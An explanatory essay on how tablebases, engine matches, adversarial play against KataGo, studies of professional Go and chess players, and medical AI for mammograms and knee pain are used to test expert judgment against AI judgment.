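Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece set in 2018, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions, some ninety times as many as seven, and Lichess reports that a full eight-piece set is "not on the horizon".

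In February 2026, however, the site released a partial set, which Marc Bourzutschky computed and put online with Niklas Fiekas. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless something is captured first, and any capture leaves seven pieces, which the existing tables already cover. A computer can therefore solve these positions without solving the other eight-piece endings. The positions in the set make up only 1.3% of all positions with eight pieces but about half of those that arise in real games, because players start with eight such pairs of pawns and often still have one near the end.

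The new tables have settled some old arguments. Garry Kasparov faced a difficult ending against Anatoly Karpov in the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match. Analysts took about thirty years to show convincingly that only one move, a bishop retreat to the corner, would have drawn, and the tables confirm their conclusion. They also show that Tigran Petrosian could have won a drawn 1976 game against Viktor Korchnoi.

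Bourzutschky and Fiekas have begun to solve some nine-piece positions that contain two pairs of facing pawns. One comes from a 2012 game between Magnus Carlsen and Levon Aronian, in which both players and a commentator missed important points. But chess begins with 32 pieces, and an engine can still give only an estimate for most positions players argue about.

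## Match results: chess and Go engines against professional judgment

For positions that tablebases don't cover, people can still test an engine by playing against it and letting the rules decide who won. The result is evidence of which player is stronger over whole games under the conditions of that match, but it doesn't show who was right about a particular move.

### What the scores prove

The best-known matches set programs against leading professionals. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, successive versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo played the European champion, Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, and then Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Between the matches with Lee and Ke, a version called AlphaGo Master played 60 fast games online. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by self-play,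 played the chess engine Stockfish. CWI, the Dutch mathematics and computing institute, keeps a record of the Go results.

The last column of the table gives the chance that one of two equally strong players would do at least as well as the winner did. The calculation ignores draws and treats the games as independent.

| Match | Result for the winner | Chance if equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ (2 wins, 1 loss, 3 draws) | 50% |
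| AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, 2015 | 5–0 | 3% |
| AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 19% |
| AlphaGo Master online, 2016–17 | 60–0 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| AlphaGo Master v. Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | 12.5% |
| AlphaZero v. Stockfish, 2018 | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | less than 1 in 10³⁸ |

The most famous matches are weak evidence on their own. Deep Blue won only one more game than Kasparov, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post about AlphaGo, calculates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form. AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee is also quite possible between equals. It impressed people because they had not expected it. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, published six weeks before the match, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer said he would bet on the human, and Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50%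 chance. The 60 online games left no reasonable doubt that AlphaGo was stronger at fast Go. After losing his second game in 2017, Ke Jie told reporters that AlphaGo had played almost like a human the year before but now played like a god of Go (Fortune, 2017).

Match results also depend on the playing conditions. Fan Hui lost all five of his formal games but won two of five informal games at a faster pace, according to notes from the University of Alberta. DeepMind first reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times without losing. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had to spend the same time on every move and had too little memory. The 1,000 games in the table used normal tournament time limits, and AlphaZero still won clearly.

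### Move 37

The most famous disagreement between a Go program and the experts came in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, on March 10, 2016. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A stone on the third line from the edge is good for securing territory along the side, while one on the fourth line is better for influence over the surrounding area.

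A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the center, to press the opponent down towards the edge. The opponent usually gains some territory there in return. A row of the opponent's stones encloses two points per stone on the third line and three on the fourth. Conventional theory held that a shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone, which has to go on the fifth line, gave away too much territory.

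Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. On move 37, AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating live in English, at first thought someone had relayed the move wrongly. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, written the next day, adds that Redmond considered a move three lines further down the board more normal. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply.

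Other reactions from the day were mixed. The programmer Anders Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, listed the move among several in the game that broke with professional habit. He called it creative and thought it made sense of two odd earlier moves by AlphaGo, the 13th and 15th. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started by the user emeraldemon, one player had read that the champion Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but he wasn't sure it was this one. Another pointed out that the professional Masaki Takemiya used to play even higher on the board to limit an opponent's territory, and would probably approve. The idea may therefore have been less foreign to human Go than people later suggested.

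After the game, Redmond praised the opening as beautiful and innovative, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Fan Hui, who was working with DeepMind by then, called the move strange but beautiful, as Nina Haikara reported for the University of Toronto. At the press conference, Lee spoke about the game as a whole. He said he was speechless, had never felt ahead and thought AlphaGo had played a "near-perfect game", according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). His best-known comment on the move itself is in the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), where he says it convinced him that the program was creative.

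A member of the DeepMind team discussed its estimate that a human would play the move only one time in 10,000 during the broadcast of the third game, and Google published the figure after the match. It came from AlphaGo's policy network, the part trained to predict the moves of human experts. It measures how unusual the move was, as far as the network could predict human play, not how good it was. DeepMind gave the same figure for a move by Lee in the fourth game that should have failed, according to later engines.

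The claim that move 37 won the game seems to be a later addition. The day after the game, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* stated that the move had not won it, citing experts who judged that Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. In a 2020 interview, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said that the stone made a pattern in the middle of the board that "ended up winning the game". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behavior, reprints Silver's account and adds a new one from his colleague Marc Lanctot, who recalls that the staff member explaining the match at DeepMind's London office paused, taken aback.

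That commentary may have been wrong. AlphaGo's evaluation put it steadily ahead late in the game. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the program had rated itself likely to win from the midway point, when professionals could not tell who was leading, the American Go E-Journal reported. The blog's author asked who, other than AlphaGo, could now check the commentators.

In 2019, KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, was used to analyze the shoulder hit AlphaGo played in game 2 against Lee Sedol. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one other exchange of moves first and then the same shoulder hit. More recent KataGo analysis is consistent with this but makes the move less remarkable. A recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which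 suggests that finding it did not take exceptionally deep calculation. KataGo also rates some other moves as about equally good and Lee's reply as good, and its estimate of the winning chances hardly changes. On this evidence, the professionals who thought the move was an error were wrong, and the people who now say it decided the game are also wrong.

### The early 3-3 invasion and the Magic Sword

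AlphaGo also played standard openings differently from experts. Go players call an established sequence of moves in a corner a *joseki*, and some are centuries old. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes two that the program changed.

In the first, one player has a stone on the fourth line from both edges of a corner, and the other invades underneath it at the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges. The invader secures the corner, but the standard sequence leaves the opponent with a strong wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers had long advised against invading early in the game, because most of the board is still empty then and the wall can be very valuable.

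AlphaGo invaded early but left out the last few exchanges of the standard sequence. This made its corner slightly less secure, but it could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later. In return, the opponent got only moderate influence. The old objection was to the invasion followed by those exchanges, and it was much weaker without them. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried AlphaGo's version in an official game, though Baker and Fan do not name the player.

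The second is a complicated family of sequences called the Magic Sword. Usually one player ends up with the corner and the other with the side. In AlphaGo's version, White lets Black shut it in behind a powerful wall and takes territory in return. Most players would have quickly rejected this because of the wall. AlphaGo then approached the wall from the outside, where Black's stones could come under attack unless Black used a move to reinforce them. Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's best players, used this line in a tournament game soon afterwards and won.

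Kim's win shows that a top professional took the idea seriously enough to risk a game on it. The win is very weak evidence that the variation is sound, since he may well have won for reasons unrelated to that corner.

### Which move deserves the credit?

Researchers who train programs on game results face the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which moves contributed to the result. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves but produces only one result. If a program has a 95% chance of winning and plays a move that reduces it to 90%, it has made a serious mistake, but it will still win nine times out of ten.

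Redmond thought AlphaGo's 48th move in its fifth game against Lee looked like a mistake, but Google wrote that it might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, which is consistent with either view. Baker and Fan describe another game, in which AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line. According to a Go proverb, only defeat lies there, and the six stones secured only four points while making the opponent stronger. They also kept the opponent's groups apart, which AlphaGo evaluated as worth the drawbacks, and it gradually gained a winning advantage. Anyone who already trusted AlphaGo would take this as an exception to the proverb, but a skeptic could reply that a player so much stronger than its opponents can win despite a bad move.

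Bad moves can also win games. In the fourth game, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead when Lee played move 78 in the middle of its territory. AlphaGo answered badly and its position collapsed. Redmond called the move brilliant and said it had enabled Lee to win. But according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, modern engines show that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after the move and would have stayed ahead with the right reply. AlphaGo's search concentrated on moves that its network rated as likely, and the network had assigned this one a probability of one in 10,000, which probably helps explain why the program was unprepared for it.

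One way to judge a move against an alternative is to start many games from the same position, half with each move, and have equally strong players finish them. If one move wins 52% of the time and the other 50%, it takes about 5,000 games with each move for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. A program can play that many games from one position, which professionals could never do.

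Self-play does something similar for openings, because the same corner positions recur. Silver recalled in the 2020 interview that AlphaGo Zero discovered the standard human joseki during its 40 days of training. It later dropped some of them in favor of its own. Finding the human joseki without people to copy supports human theory, and the program's later preferences suggest where that theory could be improved. These preferences are based on results from very large numbers of games, which are much better evidence than Kim's single win. Move 37 has no such record, because the position had probably never occurred before.

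Another way to check professional judgment is to analyze the games with a stronger engine. Go Magic reports that analysis with modern programs has reversed several human verdicts on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. For example, commentators thought Lee was comfortable early in the first game, but modern engines rate AlphaGo as already ahead. The analysis has also revealed mistakes by AlphaGo, and suggests that Fan Hui outplayed it in parts of their 2015 games.

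The second engine should be trained separately from the first. In September 2016 DeepMind published Fan Hui's detailed commentaries on the match, with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) noted that they included AlphaGo's own assessments during play. These assessments help explain why AlphaGo chose a move, but they cannot confirm that the choice was right, because they come from the engine being checked. AlphaGo Zero was a better check, since it was trained separately and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

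Even a strong engine's evaluation is an estimate. Unlike a tablebase, KataGo has not traced every line of play to the end of the game when it rates move 37 as good. Most strong Go programs since 2017 have also learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, so they can share mistakes, just as labelers can.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman program

Go programs share at least one serious mistake. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The program repeatedly played a fixed version of KataGo and learned from the results.

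The first successful attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, under scoring rules that count stones most human players would agree to remove. Go players objected that this exploited a technicality. The second attack was not open to that objection. The attacker sets up a small group of stones that cannot be captured, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of its own stones, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo detects the danger too late and loses the whole ring, which is often a large part of its position.

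In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs", an attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though it was not good at Go in the ordinary sense. It could also beat other leading Go programs without further training, so agreement between two engines is weaker evidence than it seems. People can learn the attacker's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play.

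Self-play had not taught KataGo to avoid this. In self-play, a program learns only from the situations that it and a copy of itself get into. If neither copy has learned to attack a ring, the program can misjudge rings for millions of games without losing because of it. Testing a move by having engines finish thousands of games from one position has the same limitation.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. One added specially constructed ring positions to KataGo's training. Another trained KataGo against a series of attackers, each of which had learned to beat its latest version. The third used a different type of neural network from the one Go programs normally use. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the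 same trick.

Lee's win in the fourth game had been a milder warning, because he found a weakness once, under match conditions, and lost the next game. Pelrine's attack works repeatedly against a program that would easily beat the best professionals if they played normally. KataGo is superhuman against people who play good Go in the ordinary way, but not against an amateur who knows about the ring.

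## How professional Go play changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go players now study with engines but may not consult them during games. If the engines were right where they disagreed with experts, players who learn from them should get stronger and win more often against those who don't. Researchers have looked for this improvement in the records of professional games.

### Seventy years of professional moves

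Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the winning chances after that move and after the player's. The Decision Quality Index of the player's move is

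100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97.

Scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers, but rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo won its matches and strong engines became publicly available. The analysis compares each player's moves with the same player's moves in other years, so the rise means that individual professionals improved. This method could hide earlier progress, because scores would also have stayed flat if each new generation had started out stronger than the last and then remained at the same level. Players may also have improved their play after move 60, which the index does not cover.

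Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their database. This move tends to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016–17 players began to leave known sequences earlier. To test whether the new moves were good, the researchers fitted a statistical model that controls for the player and the move number. The table shows the results as percentage-point differences in the chance of winning, compared with an ordinary move before superhuman engines.

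| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| First new move of the game | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before the engines, the first new move in a game scored 0.608 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.598 points and new moves by 1.113. This narrowed the gap by 0.515 points, but new moves still score about 0.1 points lower than other moves.

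Players could have raised their scores by memorizing what an engine plays, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorized sequence would not have helped. They also added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before the engines appeared, so that moves copied from those games would not count as new. This hardly changed the rise in new moves.

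These tests make it unlikely that players only memorized KataGo's favorite moves. They are less able to rule out other kinds of copying, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or another engine's first. The researchers conclude only that memorization cannot be the whole explanation, and leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement.

### Who improved, and when

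Most of the improvement came in the opening. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, examined 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019. They graded the moves with Leela Zero, a free engine based on the published design of AlphaGo Zero. Before February 2017, when the public first got access to a program stronger than the best professionals, each move reduced a player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. The number of serious errors, those that reduced the chance of winning by at least 10 points, fell by about a third.

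Players under 27 improved more than older ones. The difference was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had relied most on convention in the opening, when the board is nearly empty and the consequences of a move are hardest to calculate. Opening positions also recur, so players can prepare for them at home. Weaker professionals improved slightly more than the best, but both groups improved a lot. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted less interest.

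An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), tried to identify the source of South Korean professionals' improvement. It used the Go program Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves played between 2014 and 2020. From March 2016, players could see AlphaGo's moves but had to guess the reasons for them. From October 2017, they could run Leela Zero themselves and see its estimated winning chances, candidate moves and predicted continuations for any position. Move quality changed very little after March 2016 but improved clearly after October 2017. The improvement was confined to the first 50 moves of a game, with none visible between moves 51 and 140.

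Compulsory military service provided a comparison group, because players in the army had little time to study and no powerful computer. After open-source engines appeared, players outside the army improved by 0.278 points per move more than those in it. Between AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and the appearance of those engines, the difference was only 0.076, well within the margin of error. Army service might have harmed a player's game for other reasons, so Shin, Kim and Kim also looked at players who served in 2015, before the match, and found no significant effect on the quality of their moves.

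They conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions alone. But Leela Zero also gave players far more moves to learn from, including the move it would have played at every point in their own games. The study shows that being able to query an engine is more useful than watching AlphaGo's games, but it can't separate the benefit of the evaluations from that of the extra moves.

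### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In chess, researchers have tried teaching an engine's ideas to people directly. AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched these numbers for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn to use it and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each pattern.

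Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried some puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better the second time.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the same square. The pawn move leaves Black's king weaker, which in one line justifies a queen sacrifice. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever.

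That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this pattern before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Such a small improvement could easily be luck, since two successes placed at random among the eight puzzles would both fall in the last four 21% of the time. On another pattern, which involved valuing space above material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching and missed it in another afterwards. The experiment had no untaught group for comparison.

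An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move. Sometimes a grandmaster mentioned that move but chose another. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent, whereas people often choose moves that are hard for another person to answer, so some of the "wrong" answers might have been better choices in a tournament. The experiment suggests that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples, but it did not test whether those ideas help them win games.

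### Grading people with the engines they learn from

The Go studies used engines to grade players who had learned from engines, so a player who copied an engine's mistake would get a better score. Shin, Kim and Kim also used their measure to study cheating. A 13-year-old professional admitted using an engine in an online match in 2020. In the first 50 moves of that match, she lost an average of 1.02 points per move, compared with 2.35 in her other games. A good score can therefore mean either that a player has learned to play better or that the player has copied an engine.

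Engines are still much better judges of professional play than other professionals are. A program that almost always beats the best players must choose better moves on average, so if professionals' choices overall have moved much closer to the program's, their play has probably improved. The argument is weaker for any particular move, as KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones show.

The results of human games provide an independent check on the engine's evaluations. Shin, Kim and Kim found that over the first 150 moves, winners gave up 3.43 percentage points of win probability per move and losers 3.88. Each player makes 75 of those moves, so the difference adds up to about 34 points. Whatever one player gives up goes to the opponent, so this lead raises the winner's chances from 50% to about 84%. In effect, by move 150 the engine usually rated the eventual winner as ahead. This is evidence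 that its evaluations predict results between people, but an engine could pass this test and still misjudge opening moves.

A better check would compare the results of players who adopted the engines' ideas early and late. The profession's overall record cannot show improvement, because every win for one professional is a loss for another. Choi and colleagues had no records of who used an engine, so they used age as a substitute. Players under 27 won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015–16 and 58.5% in 2017–19. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, as the young players gained experience and the older ones aged. After allowing for rankings and other differences, the increase was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of it. This is weak evidence that engine study helped people win.

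Chess players were more clearly divided into those with early and late access to computers. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, who used tournament data from 1970 to 2000. Players in Western Europe could get chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players only from 1989. Access improved the performance only of players who were weaker than the computers. The computers of that period were still weaker than the best players and served mainly as practice partners, so the study is better evidence on the value of practice than on whether an engine's new ideas are sound.

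### Adoption and fashion

Professionals have a strong incentive to drop ideas that lose games. If many of them take up a move such as AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion and keep playing it for years, while their opponents search for a refutation, the move probably works for human players. Matches between programs and people cannot show this, because a program may win with a move that only programs can follow up correctly. Adoption also helps with the credit assignment problem, since players usually take up one idea at a time rather than an engine's whole style.

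But experts also follow fashion and can abandon good ideas. Shin and colleagues noticed that the quality of the first ten moves seemed to rise slightly in the 1980s and then fall again. They suggest that players may have found better openings and given them up without appreciating their value. These quality ratings also came from KataGo, but the example shows why popularity alone is weak evidence that a move is good.

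Professional style had also begun to change before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "tension", or how much the fates of groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–19 and then settled above its earlier level, close to that of engines. They link the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone. But Crazy Stone was about 1,800 rating points weaker than the best humans, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' moves after its 2015 release. Professionals may have been moving towards this style on their own. If so, their shift is modest evidence in the style's favour, because they had not learned it from a superhuman engine, although tension measures style, not strength.

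According to the review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), superhuman engines caused only a modest and short-lived disruption to openings when viewed across four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Players may therefore choose the same openings partly because ideas now spread more easily.

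Studying with engines may strengthen this convergence. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the variety of openings on an online chess platform fell as players gained experience with AI analysis. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reported that 60% of surveyed chess experts agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. If professionals all study with similar engines, their agreement about a move is weaker evidence that it is good, because they may all have learned the same mistake.

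## Medical models checked against later diagnoses, patients' reports and outcomes

Doctors who trained on the same textbooks can share mistakes, just as Go professionals who study with the same engines can, but physical evidence from a patient may show that they are all wrong. For example, a biopsy can find cancer in a breast that every reader of the scan called normal. A pathologist still has to judge the tissue under a microscope, but that judgment relies on different evidence from the scan. Such evidence often comes late, and doctors' own decisions affect which patients it exists for.

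### Following mammograms for years

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared a Google system with radiologists on old mammograms (breast X-rays). A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram in the UK, where screening is every three years, or within 27 months in the United States, where it is every one or two. She counted as free of cancer only if a later screening was clear.

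The long follow-up matters because radiologists decide who gets a biopsy. If a radiologist misses a cancer that causes no symptoms, nobody looks for it, and for a while the woman's records show no cancer. A researcher who ended follow-up after a year would count the radiologist's "normal" as correct and a model's flag on the same mammogram as a false alarm. Waiting until after the next screening round gives doctors another chance to find the cancer.

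Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a later version of the Google system on mammograms from 115,973 British women, of whom 2,001 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Screening had found 876 of these cancers at the time. Another 336, called interval cancers, came to light after a clear screening and before the next one, and the next round found the remaining 789. The result depends heavily on which cancers are counted. If only the 876 count, the screening service found every cancer by definition, and the AI flagged 91.3%. When all 2,001 count, the AI flagged 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram.

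In McKinney and colleagues' American sample, the system flagged 9.4 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologists had, and correctly cleared 5.7 points more of the healthy women. In the British sample, it correctly cleared 1.2 points more of the healthy women than the first radiologist did, and was no worse at detecting cancers, within a margin of 5 points. But two radiologists read each British mammogram, with a third opinion to settle disagreements, and the system was not shown to be better than their joint decision.

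McKinney and colleagues also had an outside company test six American radiologists on 500 of the mammograms. The system separated cancers from other cases better than any of the six. It found one cancer that all the radiologists missed, but it also missed one that they all found. Some of the radiologists had no specialist training in breast imaging, so the result is not evidence that the system was superhuman.

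In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI detected more cancers than the first radiologist but also raised more false alarms. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, while the radiologist cleared 95.2%. In a group of that size, the difference amounts to about 1,000 more false alarms, or roughly five for each of the about 208 additional cancers detected. When the researchers ran the system on new patients in London in 2023, without letting it affect their care, it flagged over 11% of women at both services until they adjusted its threshold. The first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016, and the machines, the patients and the radiologists' habits had changed since then. A model that was more accurate than radiologists on old images may need recalibrating before it is useful on new ones.

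### What a later cancer proves

When a woman is diagnosed with cancer a year after her mammogram was read as normal, the radiologist made a mistake only if the tumor was visible on the mammogram. It may have been present but invisible, or it may not have existed yet.

Other radiologists can check whether the original readers missed a cancer by going back to the mammogram knowing that cancer followed. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, did this for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss program. Radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82, even in hindsight, and classified the other 37 as potentially missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of three-dimensional mammography, reviewers judged that the original readers had clearly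 missed 8 of 46 cancers. Another 19 showed only slight signs, and the remaining 19 showed none.

A later diagnosis shows whether a woman developed cancer, but not whether the radiologist should have noticed it. Experts still have to judge that, and because they know the diagnosis, they may see signs they would have dismissed in routine work.

A model can also get credit for a correct prediction that it made for the wrong reason. The AI that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, but it also flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, so it would have flagged some of the cancers by chance. It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged and the site of the tumor in 58.1%. This suggests that it marked the tumor itself in about 15% of all interval cancers (58.1% of 25.0%), although the researchers had records of the exact site from only two of the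 five screening services.

Some other systems have done better and some worse. In the study of 46 interval cancers, the AI marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, in patients with earlier breast surgery or clips left by a biopsy, the tool marked the eventual cancer in only 3 of 18 cases and a different part of the breast in 7. A radiologist who followed one of those wrong marks might have found nothing and sent the patient home.

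A high score may still be informative when the AI has not marked the correct spot, because some breasts may look more likely to develop cancer, whether or not a tumor is visible yet. In the Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the tenth of examinations with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers that screening detected and 38% of the interval cancers. A score like this could help a clinic decide who needs another scan, but it does not show that the radiologist misread the first one.

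Follow-up can also show that a model's alarm was false. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined mammograms that had scored in the top 5% although both radiologists had called them normal. It included only women whose next two screening rounds were also clear. These women went up to six years without a cancer, so the high scores were probably false alarms.

### Patients' own reports of pain

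Patients are the best authorities on some facts, such as whether their knees hurt. Osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joints deteriorate, is a common cause of knee pain. Radiologists usually grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from research on white British populations in the 1950s. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even among those with the same grade. Much of the additional pain therefore seemed to come from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

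In 2021 researchers tested that explanation by training a neural network to predict pain from the X-rays. They used 36,369 observations of 4,172 American patients who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The patients had answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. Their answers produced a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained the network on about two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

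Radiologists' judgments did play a part in the training. For each knee, the network adjusted its settings to reduce

(*y* − *ŷ*)² + λ Σ (*c* − *ĉ*)²,

where *y* is the pain the patient reported, *ŷ* is the network's prediction of it, and the sum covers 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade. The weight λ determines how much these features matter. Predicting them helped the network learn what is medically relevant in an X-ray, but the researchers chose λ and the other settings according to how well the network predicted pain.

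Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity accounts for, the researchers fitted the equation

pain score = *a* + *b* × (patient is Black) + *c* × severity.

Here *b* is the gap that remains between patients whose knee disease is equally severe by that measure. With the radiologists' grades, the remaining gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of the original gap. With the network's predictions, it was 6.1 points, so the predictions accounted for 43%.

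The network's scores also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did among patients of the same race, which suggests that the network was not just recognizing race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. It still did better when the researchers reduced its scores to five levels, so the result was not just an effect of using a finer scale. A network trained on no Black patients accounted for less of the gap than networks trained on the same number of patients from all groups, but still more than the radiologists' grades did.

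The radiologists may still have graded the X-rays correctly. A grade describes visible damage to the joint, so a knee with little visible damage can deserve a low grade however much it hurts. The researchers chose to predict pain instead, and their result is evidence against inferring the cause of the pain from the grade. If the grade leaves out features associated with pain, two knees with the same grade may not be equally diseased, and pain that the grade cannot explain may still come from the knee.

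Doctors also use the grades when deciding on treatment, and patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee would be considered for surgery if the patient had severe pain and the X-ray showed severe damage. When they replaced the grades with the network's scores, the share of Black patients' knees that met the rule rose from 11% to 22%. But a patient's report of pain cannot show that surgery would relieve it. Testing that would require a trial of surgery in patients whom the network and the grades classify differently.

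A pain report also does not show what causes the pain, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. Still, among patients who began with the same pain, those the network scored worse by one standard deviation, a typical difference between patients, had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at a later visit. But the scores explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, so neither is a good substitute for asking a patient about their pain.

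### Patients whom nobody tested

Any patient can report pain, but a hospital has test results only for the patients doctors chose to test. Researchers call such records selective labels. Suppose that 1,000 people come to an emergency department with symptoms that could mean a heart attack. Doctors test 100 of them and find blocked arteries in 20. A model rates 30 of the other 900 as high risk. If researchers leave out the untested patients, they cannot tell whether the doctors or the model was right about those 30, and if they count the untested patients as healthy, they assume that the doctors were right about all 900.

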